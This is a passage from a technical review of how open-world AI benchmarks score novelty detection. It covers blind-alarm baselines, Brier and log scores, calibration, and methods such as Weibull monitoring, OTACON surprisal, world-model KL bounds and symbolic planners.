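These numbers allow a rough check of whether Shiro and BamBirds, with a CDT of 5 and 6 per cent, simply reported novelty from the first game, as suspected. Shiro scored 1.95 at each of the three levels, which is the score for detecting novelty in the first novel game in one trial out of 20 and failing in the other 19. An agent that always reported novelty would get this score if one trial per level began with a novel game. That would make three such trials out of 60, fewer than the expected five or six or so, but the difference could easily be chance.

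This is only an inference, because an agent that rarely raises an alarm could have similar figures if it happened to recognise the change at once in a few trials. Xue and colleagues do not report the share of trials with a false alarm, which would distinguish the two cases. It would be about 95 per cent for an agent that raises the alarm constantly and close to zero for one that rarely does.

A late alarm would have scored far higher. No AIBIRDS trial had more than 10 normal games before the novelty, so an alarm in game 11 could never come before the novelty. An agent that always raised its alarm in game 11, without looking at the screen, would have made a correct detection in every trial. Its delay would be between 1 and 11 games, depending on when the novelty began, and its detection score would be between 29 and 39. With all starting points equally likely, it would score 34, compared with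 the 26.32 that won OpenMIND the award.

The same trick works in the experiment by Pinto and colleagues, where an alarm in game 21 never comes before the novelty. It would give a CDT of 100 per cent, no false alarms and an average of five missed games. Of the ten results they report, only Agent B's on novelty 14 is better, with a CDT of 100 per cent and a delay of 4.30.

The competing teams could not have used this strategy deliberately, because the organisers did not tell them how many normal games to expect. The blind alarm is therefore a reference point for their scores, and they should not be expected to have beaten it. But it shows how much of the score depends on keeping the settings secret. Once the organisers have published the range, they can't safely use it again. A fixed change point would be worse, since anyone who knew it could get a perfect score. SAIL-ON moved the change point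 between repetitions of a trial. Holder and colleagues explain this as a way to make the results statistically valid, but it also makes a blind alarm less effective.

Evaluators could make blind alarms less effective by including trials in which nothing changes. An agent that always raises an alarm in game 11 would be wrong in all of these trials. If half of all trials had no novelty and evaluators counted silence as correct, no blind strategy could get more than half the trials right. AIBIRDS included ten trials without a novelty, but its detection award covered only the trials with one, so false alarms in the other ten did not affect it. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* also tests for false alarms in the unchanged training environment and reports them separately from the delay.

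## How can stated confidence and level be scored?

Evaluators can score a stated probability by measuring how far it was from what happened. Standard statistical scores do this and extend easily to probabilities for novelty levels. Several open-world benchmarks collect such probabilities, but their published measures mostly use them to decide whether the agent raised an alarm.

### What a threshold discards

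Suppose three agents play a trial with equal numbers of normal and novel games, and any report above 0.5 counts as an alarm. The hesitant agent reports 0.49 in every normal game and 0.51 in every novel one. The confident agent reports 0.05 and 0.95. The cautious agent reports 0.05 and 0.45, so it never raises an alarm.

| Agent | Before the change | After the change | Correctly detected | Games missed | Brier score | Log score |
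|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | 0 | 0.2401 | 0.673 |
| Confident | 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| Cautious | 0.05 | 0.45 | No | None detected | 0.1525 | 0.425 |

The last two columns measure error, so lower is better. CDT and detection delay are the same for the hesitant and confident agents, although a supervisor would probably treat a 51 per cent chance of a change differently from a 95 per cent chance. The hesitant agent also beats the cautious one on CDT, even though its reported probability rose by only 0.02 when the change came, compared with 0.40 for the cautious agent. The cautious agent does better than the hesitant one on the Brier and log scores.

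Pinto and colleagues note that researchers use three main groups of measures for classifiers, based on thresholds, ranks and probabilities. The standard measures they compare all depend on a threshold, and they don't discuss any probability measures. Yet they describe the perfect agent as one whose probability estimates are low before the change and peak as soon as it happens.

The best-known rank measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It needs no threshold, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so all three agents in the table would get a perfect 1.

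In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) criticise AUROC for a different reason. They argue that a system that has to act must choose a threshold, and that the choice should depend on how serious misses and false alarms would be. They tested detectors on images that an agent saw while building a pogo stick in Polycraft. NDCC, a modified image classifier, had the highest AUROC. But with thresholds set to catch 95 per cent of novel images, NDCC correctly passed only 9 per cent of normal images, while an autoencoder, a simpler network that learns to reconstruct normal images, passed 22 per cent.

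Accurate probabilities would make it much easier to choose a threshold. If a false alarm causes a loss of *F* and a miss causes a loss of *M*, the best policy is to raise an alarm when the probability of a change exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm would use a threshold of 0.2, and someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss would use 0.8. Both could use the same reports if the probabilities are accurate.

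### The Brier score and the log score

Let *q* be the reported probability that the change has happened, and let *y* be 1 in a novel game and 0 in a normal one. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference over *N* games:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 for perfect reports to 1 for reports that are certain and always wrong. An agent that reports 0.5 every time scores 0.25. A hesitant agent that is off by 0.49 in every game scores 0.49², or 0.2401, while a confident agent that is off by 0.05 scores 0.0025.

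The log score uses the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\big]$$

The Brier and log scores differ most when an agent is confidently wrong. In a novel game, lowering the reported probability of novelty from 0.1 to 0.01 worsens the Brier score only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the log score from 2.3 to 4.6. If the agent reports exactly 0, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite.

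Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true probability. To see why for the Brier score, suppose the agent's own estimate is *p* but it reports *q*. Its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The reported probability *q* affects only the first term of the expected Brier score, (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals the agent's actual belief *p*. An agent that is 75 per cent sure of a change expects a score of 0.1875 if it reports 0.75, and 0.25 if it reports either 0.5 or 1. The expected log score is −*p* ln *q* − (1−*p*) ln(1−*q*), and setting its derivative with respect to *q* to zero also gives *q* = *p*.

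Some reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. If evaluators used the absolute difference between *q* and *y* instead of the squared difference, the same agent would expect a score of 0.75 − 0.5*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1. The agent would therefore do best by claiming a certainty it doesn't have. This matters because developers tune their agents to whatever evaluators measure.

### Why calibration is not enough

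Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which a reliability diagram shows as a graph. Evaluators sort the agent's reported probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the share of games in each bin that were novel against the bin's average reported probability. If the agent is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the agent overstated the chance of novelty.

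Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{q}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of reports in bin *b*, and the barred terms are the average report and the share of novel games in that bin.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without detecting novelty. Suppose a trial has 20 normal games followed by 30 novel ones. An agent that reports 0.6 every time has an ECE of zero, because 60 per cent of the games are novel. Another agent reports 0.1 in every normal game and 0.9 in every novel one. Its reports separate the two kinds of game perfectly, but they are slightly underconfident, so its ECE is 0.1. An evaluator who used only ECE would prefer the first agent.

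The Brier score gives the better ranking, with 0.24 for the constant agent and 0.01 for the other. If all the reports in each bin are equal, it splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is calculated like ECE, but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how much the share of novel games differs between bins, and therefore how well the reports distinguish novel games from the others. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of games, and is 0.24 for both agents. The constant agent has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The informative agent scores 0.01 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.01.

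Reliability diagrams are still useful because they show whether an agent tends to be overconfident or underconfident, but they can look more precise than they are. In the experiment by Pinto and colleagues, each agent made at least 5,500 reports for each novelty, but these came from only 50 trials. An agent that is slow to notice a change gives many low reports in a row in the same trial, so the reports are far from independent. Evaluators should therefore resample whole trials, not single games, when they estimate the uncertainty of a diagram or a score.

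### Scoring the novelty level

For levels, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the possible answers:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{levels}} = \sum_{k=0}^{8}(q_k - y_k)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for the true level and 0 for the others. Suppose the true level is 6, and the agent reports 0.5 for level 6, 0.3 for level 7 and 0.2 for level 2. Its score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. For reports that add up to 1, this version runs from 0 to 2, so evaluators shouldn't compare its values directly with the single-probability version. The log score is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and doesn't depend on how the agent divided the other half.

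The log score is risky with the format in *CartPole Domain*, which treats omitted levels as having zero probability. The agent in the example omitted level 1. If that had been the true level, the agent's log score would be infinite, and so would its average across reports. Its Brier score would be bad but finite, at 1.38. An infinite penalty may be fair for an agent that declares the true level impossible, but this agent may have omitted level 1 only because it seemed unlikely. Evaluators could replace every zero with a small value such as 0.001, which caps the penalty at 6.9 but makes the score slightly improper for very small probabilities. They could also require agents to list all nine levels.

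They would also have to make sure that the probabilities add up to 1, which WSU's instructions don't require. Otherwise an agent could send 1.0 for every level and get a perfect log score of zero. The Brier score would penalize this, since eight of the nine probabilities would be off by 1, giving a score of 8.

An advantage of the log score is that it separates detection from classification. Take a report that gives 0.15 to level 0 (no change), 0.60 to level 1 and 0.25 to level 6, when the true level is 1. The agent gives a change of some kind a probability of 0.85, and given a change, it gives level 1 a probability of 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. The total splits accordingly:

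$$-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51 = \underbrace{-\ln 0.85}_{0.16} \; \underbrace{-\ln 0.71}_{0.35}$$

Most of this agent's error comes from its uncertainty about the level. Splitting the error this way would have helped in the CartPole test by Boult and colleagues, where the agent scored zero on describing some novelties mainly because it had not detected them.

Some mistakes about the level may deserve partial credit. Evaluators could base it on broader categories rather than the distance between level numbers, because the levels don't form a scale. The final hierarchy, as Holder and colleagues present it, has three such categories: single entities (levels 1 to 3), multiple entities (4 and 5) and complex phenomena (6 to 8). Evaluators could calculate one Brier score for the levels and another for the categories, then average them. In the example with true level 6, the agent gave 0.8 to complex phenomena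 and 0.2 to single entities, so its category score is 0.08 and its average is 0.23. If it had given level 3 the 0.3 it gave level 7, its average would be 0.44.

This average is still proper because both of its parts are. Giving half marks for any probability on a related level would be improper, because the agent would do best to put all its probability on one level.

The categories may not reflect which mistakes are most excusable, though. WSU's sample novelties for levels 3 and 7 have identical hints, so an agent could easily confuse them, but the two levels belong to different categories. Grouping levels by how hard they are to tell apart from the agent's observations would be fairer, and the groups would then differ between domains.

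### What benchmarks collect and what they score

No open-world benchmark appears to have published a Brier score, log score or calibration error for its agents' novelty reports, or any score for a set of level probabilities. The main documents contain none, though a less visible paper may. SAIL-ON's eight measures, like those of Gamage and colleagues and *NovelGym*, cover only detection and task performance. Pinto and colleagues left characterization to future work, which they said would assess whether an agent correctly detects what is novel and understands its impact.

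SAIL-ON's software for images, documents and video collects some information that it does not score. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Metric API* documents a detection function that receives a probability of novelty for every sample but returns only standard classification measures, such as accuracy. Another function receives the agent's probabilities for all the known classes but checks only whether the right class is the agent's first choice or among its top three. The software also has columns for details such as pen pressure and slant angle in handwriting, and spatial and temporal attributes in video, but none of the functions documented for those two tasks scores them.

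The evaluation of a Monopoly agent in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) shows how much information evaluators can lose when they don't score the type of novelty an agent names. The agent is designed to name the type and work out the new value of a changed rule. For example, if it expects a player with 500 in cash to have 450 left after paying a jail fine of 50, but observes 477, it infers that the fine is now 23. An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 novelties using four measures, none of which directly scored the type it named: correct detections, false alarms, and task performance before and after the change. The agent detected every novelty correctly except for 20 per cent of the hard relation novelties.

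Three studies come closer to scoring characterization. In the study by Boult and colleagues, human graders judged whether the agent's descriptions were right or wrong. The agent also reported a probability of novelty in each episode, but the study gives no score for it.

Feeney and colleagues measured how well image-recognition systems could sort unlabelled pictures into groups, some of which contained new kinds of object. Their best system correctly grouped 84 per cent of images from classes for which it had labelled examples, but only 42 per cent of images from new classes, even though it was given the number of new classes in advance. This tests whether a system can tell new classes apart, but the system doesn't have to report a novelty level or its confidence.

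Chadwick and colleagues use the mission's outcome to infer whether an agent characterized the novelty. Their simulated fighter jet scores 1 if it destroys its target in time with no friendly losses, 0.5 if it avoids losses in time but does not destroy the target, and 0 otherwise. They treat a score of 1 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty accurately and characterized it successfully. But this score measures task performance, because an agent whose usual route happened to avoid the new danger would also score 1.

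*Prioritizing the Essential* (2025) also describes a lack of consensus on how to evaluate methods that detect new classes in data streams. It points out that the measures need to take time into account.

If the evaluators kept their records, they could calculate Brier scores for some past tests without running the agents again. For example, Xue and colleagues recorded a probability for every game in the 2021 AIBIRDS competition. Ranking the teams by these scores would be unfair, though, because the fixed threshold gave them no reason to make the probabilities accurate.

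### Combining the reports in a trial

An agent reports many probabilities in one trial, so evaluators have to decide how to combine them. Averaging over all the games makes the score depend on the length of the trial. Suppose an agent reports 0.05 until it has missed ten novel games, and 0.95 from then on. In a trial with 10 normal and 40 novel games, its average Brier score is 0.18. With 100 novel games it is 0.08, although the agent took just as long to notice the change.

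Adding up the squared errors in each trial largely solves this problem. The agent's total is 9.1 in the short trial and 9.3 in the long one. Evaluators can then average these totals over trials. They could instead score only the final report in each trial, which would show whether the agent eventually recognised the change but not how long it took.

Evaluators might also want the games just after the change to count for more, since a warning is most useful then. But this makes the score improper, because the weight of a game then depends on whether the change has happened, which is the very thing the agent is estimating. Suppose these early novel games count four times as much as normal ones. An agent that gives a change a probability of 0.2 would get its best expected score by reporting

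$$\frac{4 \times 0.2}{4 \times 0.2 + 0.8} = 0.5$$

It is safer to leave the total unweighted and also plot the average error for the first novel game, the second and so on. The plot would show how quickly the agent's estimate rises, without rewarding exaggerated estimates.

A raw total also needs a point of comparison, because an agent can earn a good one without looking at the game. If every number of normal games from 0 to 10 were equally likely in AIBIRDS, an agent that knew this could report 1/11 in the first game, 2/11 in the second and so on up to 1 in game 11. Its average total would be only 1.8. An agent that kept reporting 0.05 until it had missed nine novel games, then jumped to 0.95, would total about 8.2. The first agent's strategy, like the blind alarms, is only a reference point for judging the scores.

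Totals are also hard to compare between novelties. Some novelties are almost undetectable for a given agent, as the interaction novelties were in the test by Boult and colleagues. An agent that detects no change should report a low probability of novelty, but its squared error will then be close to 1 in every novel game. Evaluators should therefore compare agents on the same set of novelties.

The total already includes detection delay. If an agent reports only 0 or 1, its total is the number of games it gets wrong. In a correctly detected trial where the agent keeps reporting 1 after detection, that number equals the delay. A separate penalty for delay would therefore count the delay twice.

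But the Brier score can't replace CDT because, like accuracy, it gives the same penalty to an alarm two games late as to one two games early. Evaluators who care about false alarms should publish the detection measures next to the Brier score. Multiplying the measures, as AIBIRDS did with CDT and speed, would give a single ranking, but the product would generally not be a proper scoring rule.

Even separate scores can conflict if every agent has the same alarm threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, an agent that understates its probability to avoid an alarm gets a worse expected Brier score. Letting each agent declare its own threshold, as Pinto and colleagues do, avoids this conflict.

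## How do agents compute the probability they report?

Most agents build a model of normal experience, measure how far each new experience departs from it and add up the evidence over time. They then convert the result into a probability or an alarm. Some methods skip a step, and the resulting number is often not strictly a probability.

### From odd readings to an alarm

Agents accumulate evidence because a normal world also produces odd readings. Suppose an odd reading occurs, on average, once in every 10,000 time steps of CartPole. Thirty normal episodes of 200 steps contain 6,000 steps, so an agent that raised an alarm at the first odd reading would have a 45 per cent chance of spoiling the trial before the change. An agent that waits for several odd episodes avoids most of these false alarms but reports real changes later.

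By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world has changed depends on how often changes occur, how likely the observations are in a normal world and how likely they are in a changed one. From normal training episodes, an agent can learn only how likely its observations are in a normal world. Many agents therefore report an uncalibrated score. It rises with the evidence, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the agent will be right nine times out of ten.

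Five methods cover most of the range:

| Method | Model of normal experience | Sign of departure | Accumulation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull agent (CartPole) | Extreme values of 64 quantities | More extreme values | Over time steps, then episodes | Uncalibrated score from 0 to 1 |
| OTACON (smart homes) | Joint distribution of the data | Unlikely data | Change-point detector | Probability that depends on the detector's assumptions |
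| World-model bound (video games, simulated robots) | Learned simulator | Failed prediction of the next image | None | Yes-or-no flag at each time step |
| Symbolic planner (Polycraft) | Facts and rules | Contradiction | None | Yes-or-no flag |
| Pass-rate detectors (NovPhy) | Usual rate of success | Change in that rate | Over 5 or 10 tasks | Yes-or-no flag |

### Extreme values in CartPole

The CartPole agent that Boult and colleagues tested plans by simulating each possible push one or two steps ahead, which gives it a prediction to compare with what happens next. The predictions are never exact because the test software truncates the positions and speeds it sends, so the agent can't recreate the true state. The agent therefore has to distinguish novelty from its own simulation errors.

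The agent tracks 64 quantities. Of these, 34 describe where objects are at the start of an episode, 9 describe how fast things move, and 21 are prediction errors. To learn what is normal, it records these quantities over 3,000 normal runs. It uses only the first 40 steps of each run because later steps contain more collisions, which produce unusual values even in a normal world.

For each quantity, the agent then fits a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values. The choice comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three types of curve, much as averages tend to follow a bell curve. Engineers use the same theory to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be. For a new reading *x*, the fitted curve gives

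$$F(x) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{\xi}} \quad \text{for } x > \mu$$

where μ marks the start of the tail, σ its spread and ξ its shape. If the curve for ball speed had μ = 2, σ = 1 and ξ = 2, a speed of 2.5 would give 0.22 and a speed of 4 would give 0.98. Any speed below 2 would give 0.

At every time step, the agent adds up the 64 results. The sum can exceed 1, so it is already not a probability. Over an episode, the sums form a list, and the agent compares the list's distribution with the one from normal episodes. It does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For two bell curves, with *t* for the test episode and *n* for normal episodes, it is

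$$\text{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t^2 + (\mu_t - \mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the sums normally average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An episode with an average of 0.12 and the same standard deviation has a divergence of 0.02, while one with an average of 0.3 has a divergence of 2.

The agent converts the divergence into a value between 0 and 1 and accumulates these values over episodes, with some smoothing so that one collision doesn't dominate. It declares a change when the total passes 0.99. Boult and colleagues found that very short episodes, in which the pole falls almost at once, gave too little data for the comparison, so they made the agent raise its estimate after several failures in a row, by an amount they call ad hoc.

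The agent reports the result as the probability that the world has changed, but it is an uncalibrated score. The summing, smoothing and ad hoc increase are reasonable ways to improve novelty detection, but they don't ensure that the world has changed in 70 per cent of the cases where the agent reports 0.7.

As an alarm, it worked very well on the agent and action novelties, all of which it detected, and it raised no false alarms in any of the 360 runs. To test whether the Weibull curves were responsible, Boult and colleagues built a second version that used bell curves (Gaussian distributions) for the 64 quantities and was otherwise identical. The first attempt raised a false alarm in every trial. They then made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the average, which produced these results:

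| Novelty level | Version | Correctly detected | False alarms | Mean delay (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Weibull | 100% | 0% | 3.76 |
| Agents | Gaussian | 72% | 28% | 2.67 |
| Actions | Weibull | 100% | 0% | 8.57 |
| Actions | Gaussian | 77% | 23% | 4.91 |

Boult and colleagues attribute the difference to how often some quantities take extreme values. These values are much more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts, so the Gaussian version repeatedly reports ordinary extremes as novel.

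That is plausible, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the Gaussian version because the study doesn't compare the two versions at the same rate of false alarms. The Gaussian version's correct detections and false alarms add up to 100 per cent at both levels, so it never missed a change. Its correct detections were also faster. A higher threshold might have removed many of its false alarms while making it somewhat slower.

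Both versions failed on the relation and interaction novelties. Boult and colleagues call these nuisance novelties, changes that matter by the evaluators' measure but leave the agent's performance within its normal range. They attribute the failures to the choice of monitored quantities, most of which the agent needed for control, and conclude that an agent should also monitor things that seem irrelevant to its task.

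### Surprisal in smart homes

OTACON, the system that Holder, Eaves and colleagues built for their smart-home test, replaces the 64 separate curves with one model of all the data. The agent must use data from motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise which of 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping, a resident is doing. Each episode is one day, and a trial has 200 days. The novelty begins at a random point between days 30 and 50, and the developers learned what the novelties were only after the evaluation.

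OTACON runs alongside an ordinary classifier that labels the activities. It first learns a joint probability distribution from the classifier's training data, and it can also monitor the classifier's outputs and accuracy. For each new record *x*, it calculates the surprisal:

$$s = -\ln p(x)$$

A record with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Because the distribution is joint, OTACON can detect odd combinations of ordinary events. For example, movement in the kitchen at 3 a.m. may be rare even if movement in the kitchen and readings at 3 a.m. are each common.

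A change-point detector then looks for a lasting shift in the stream of surprisals. It assigns a probability to every possible time since the last change and updates these probabilities as data arrive. When the probability of a change passes a threshold, OTACON takes the most likely time of the change as the start of the novelty. It then discards the data from before that time and retrains the classifier on the data that came after. OTACON therefore estimates when the change began, which none of the common report formats include.

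This method comes closest of the five to producing a true probability, because its detector makes explicit assumptions about how often changes happen and how the data behave afterwards. The accuracy of the probability depends on those assumptions, and Holder, Eaves and colleagues evaluated only the alarms, not the probabilities.

They compared OTACON with two standard drift detectors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) detects concept drift by monitoring the classifier's error rate. IncKS detects drift in the data themselves by checking whether the distribution of each feature has shifted, and it raises an alarm once enough features have. With their usual settings, both raised false alarms almost immediately, so the researchers tuned DDM to start checking for change only after 10,000 records and IncKS to require a shift in 60 per cent of features. Each novelty had 90 trials. In each cell, the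 first figure is the share of correctly detected trials and the second is the share with a false alarm.

| Novelty | OTACON | IncKS | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra sensors | 17% / 0% | 22% / 78% | 19% / 80% |
| 2. Changed routine | 94% / 3% | 12% / 88% | 0% / 100% |
| 3. Different resident | 90% / 2% | 89% / 11% | 4% / 96% |
| 4. Sensors off in one room | 17% / 1% | 37% / 63% | 21% / 77% |
| 5. Visitors | 91% / 9% | 87% / 14% | 2% / 98% |
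| 6. Cold triggers motion sensors | 57% / 11% | 90% / 9% | 7% / 92% |
| 7. Pretended walks | 87% / 0% | 28% / 72% | 24% / 76% |
| 8. Speeded-up days | 22% / 0% | 29% / 71% | 21% / 77% |

OTACON is clearly the best overall, mainly because it raises false alarms in only about 3 per cent of trials on average, compared with 51 per cent for IncKS and 87 per cent for DDM. The one clear exception is the cold novelty, which IncKS correctly detected in far more trials. This makes sense because cold sets off motion sensors all over the house, and IncKS tests for this kind of widespread shift.

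The false alarms of IncKS probably depend more on the home than on the novelty. A false alarm comes before the novelty is introduced, so the novelty can't cause it. The researchers tested novelties 3, 5 and 6 in the first two homes, where IncKS raised false alarms in 9 to 14 per cent of trials. They tested the other five in the third and fourth homes, where it did so in 63 to 88 per cent, so one setting evidently didn't suit all four homes.

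OTACON itself did poorly on novelties 1, 4 and 8, missing most of these changes. When it did detect the extra sensors, it took 103 days on average. An alarm on a random day among the roughly 160 novel days would have come sooner, after about 80 days on average. Holder, Eaves and colleagues explain that these novelties did little harm to the classifier's performance, so the agent had little reason to detect them.

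That explanation is strange for a method based on surprisal, because sensors that had always read zero should produce high surprisal when they suddenly start working. But OTACON also adapts only if performance has dropped. If it doesn't report a change until it starts to adapt, this rule would explain the missed detections, and OTACON may have detected more changes than it reported.

### Mismatch in a learned world model

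Some reinforcement-learning agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* uses the errors of such a model to signal novelty without a manually tuned threshold.

The main experiments use a world model called DreamerV2. At each time step, it has a summary *h* of everything that has happened so far and a new image *x*. It combines them into a compact description *z* of the current situation. The model can produce four probability distributions for *z*, depending on what information it receives:

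- *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*), from both the history and the image, which is its best description
- *p*(*z* | *h*), from the history alone, which is its prediction before it sees the image
- *p*(*z* | *x*), from the image alone, with the history blanked out
- *p*(*z*), from neither

Write *P* for the best description, *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*). The method treats an image as normal if

$$\text{KL}[P \,\|\, p(z|h)] \;\le\; \text{KL}[P \,\|\, p(z)] - \text{KL}[P \,\|\, p(z|x)]$$

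and flags it as novel otherwise. The left side is the agent's surprise, or how far its prediction was from the best description. Training pushes this towards zero.

The right side measures how much the image would help a model without any memory. It comes from the cross-entropy *H*(*P*, *Q*), a measure of how poorly a distribution *Q* predicts outcomes drawn from *P*. Blank out the history, and compare how well the model does without the image and with it:

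$$H(P,\,p(z)) - H(P,\,p(z|x))$$

Cross-entropy is the entropy of *P* plus a KL divergence, *H*(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*P*) + KL[*P* ‖ *Q*]. The entropy of *P* appears in both terms and cancels, leaving the right side of the bound, which also equals the average of ln(*p*(*z* | *x*)/*p*(*z*)) over *P*.

In a familiar world, the history already predicts most of what the image shows, so the surprise on the left side is small. A model without memory would still gain a lot of information from the same image, so the right side is large and the inequality holds. After a change, the prediction fails and the left side grows. If the image itself looks unfamiliar, the model also interprets it poorly without the history, so the right side shrinks. If the right side becomes negative, the image always counts as novel, because the left side is a KL divergence, which is never below zero.

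One of the test novelties is a door that no longer opens, even with the right key. Suppose *z* has only two values, "open" and "shut". The agent has just used the key, so the model gives "open" a probability of 0.9 based on the history. With no information, the model gives each value 0.5.

| | Normal door | Broken door |
|---|---|---|
| History alone | 0.9 open | 0.9 open |
| Image alone | 0.8 open | 0.8 shut |
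| Both | 0.95 open | 0.95 shut |
| Left side (surprise) | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Right side (value of the image) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Verdict | Normal | Novel |

The right side acts as a threshold, but the model recalculates it for each image, so users don't have to set it. This matters because choosing a threshold usually requires some idea of how large the changes will be, and novelties are supposed to be unforeseen.

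However, the bound isn't a theorem, so the case for the method rests on its results. If the model is correct and the surprise is exactly zero, the bound reduces to the condition that the image is not misleading on average. The researchers call the bound a useful approximation outside this ideal case. They warn that it could fail in a normal world simply because KL divergences don't behave like ordinary distances.

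The researchers trained agents in normal versions of MiniGrid, four Atari games and several simulated robots, then introduced changes without retraining. They compared the bound with two other methods, tuning both for each environment. RIQN, an existing method, uses five networks to predict each feature of the next observation and runs a CUSUM chart on the errors. PP-Mare, which the researchers built, compares the image the world model predicted with the one it reconstructs after receiving the real image.

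The clearest advantage of the bound is its low rate of false alarms in unchanged environments:

| Environment | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1% or less | 4% | 17% |
| Kangaroo | 1% or less | 1% or less | 39% |
| Freeway | 1% or less | 1% or less | 24% |
| Seaquest | 1% or less | 1% or less | 43% |
| MiniGrid | 1% or less | 3% | 52% |

The results for speed are more mixed. These are average delays in time steps for six of the novelties:

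| Novelty | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys disappear | 0.96 | 41.3 | 93.1 |
| Seaquest: gravity gets stronger | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| CartPole: pole gets heavier | 51.9 | 45.4 | 6.2 |
| Four-legged robot: joints get slightly stiffer | 89.8 | 49.1 | 94.3 |

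The KL bound was the fastest method for 10 of the 12 Atari novelties but for only 7 of the 24 robot novelties, with one tie. It seems to be best at detecting changes that are obvious in a single image and worse at detecting subtle changes in how things move. For the stiffer joints of the four-legged robot, its score had an AUROC of about 0.51, so it barely separated novel steps from normal ones. RIQN was faster for most of the CartPole novelties, but its false alarm rate there was as high as 68 per cent.

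The method outputs a yes-or-no flag at each time step. The researchers use the surprise as a score to calculate AUROC, but the method doesn't convert it into a probability. It also doesn't accumulate evidence, so a single violation counts as a detection. This may be one reason it is slow to detect subtle physical changes, which might be clearer over many steps.

A world model can also lead to unchanged parts of the environment being flagged as novel because the agent rarely saw them in training. In one MiniGrid task, the agent always learned to cross the room from left to right, so it rarely saw the back of the door. When the researchers later disabled the goal, the bound often flagged the back of the door instead of the goal, and its accuracy was 49 per cent. After they trained the agent from both sides of the room, accuracy rose to 91 per cent.

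The policy's uncertainty about its next action was not a good substitute for the world model's surprise, because the two were only weakly related. An agent can therefore act decisively in a world that its model no longer predicts.

### Broken expectations in a planning agent

A planning agent can detect novelty by logic instead of statistics. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy et al., 2021) describes such an agent for Polycraft. To plan how to make a pogo stick, the agent uses a knowledge base of facts, such as where the trees are, and rules, such as what each action does.

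After every action, the agent updates the knowledge base with the effects it expects. It then senses its surroundings and compares them with the knowledge base. If they match, it continues with its plan. If it finds an object of a known type in an unexpected place, such as a new tree, it corrects its records. If it finds something of an unknown type, or if a specific prediction fails, it sends a novelty report.

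In one test, a fence appears around the crafting table as soon as the agent collects its last ingredient. The agent's knowledge base lists the squares next to the table as empty, but in each one the agent senses a "fence", a material it has never encountered. It reports the novelty and adds the fence to its knowledge base. It assumes the fence is breakable, as it does for any material not marked as unbreakable, and plans a route through it.

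Muhammad and colleagues also reversed the test by making the agent believe that a fence would appear. When none did, the agent reported that mismatch with its expectations too, even though the world was normal by the evaluators' standards.

The agent outputs a yes-or-no flag. A contradiction doesn't come in degrees, which may be why the Polycraft code from the Tufts laboratory has no field for confidence. The agent doesn't accumulate evidence, because one failed prediction is enough to report novelty in a world where actions always have the same effects. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that in a world with some randomness, a failed prediction may only mean that the agent's knowledge of its actions is incomplete.

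An outside team tested the agent on 180 scenarios that the developers had not seen. Its precision was 100 per cent, so it never reported a novelty that wasn't there. Its recall was 84.5 per cent overall. Recall was 90 to 100 per cent for new classes of object, such as an unfamiliar axe, depending on the difficulty, but only 64 to 68 per cent for changed attributes of familiar objects.

The misses occurred because, in some scenarios, the evaluators changed the material of the walls around the area, and the agent had no expectations about what the walls were made of. Longer observation would not have helped. The spread of the results fits this explanation. The agent apparently flagged a change every time or not at all, since the standard deviation of recall was 36.2 percentage points, which is what one would get if recall in each trial were either 0 or 100 per cent.

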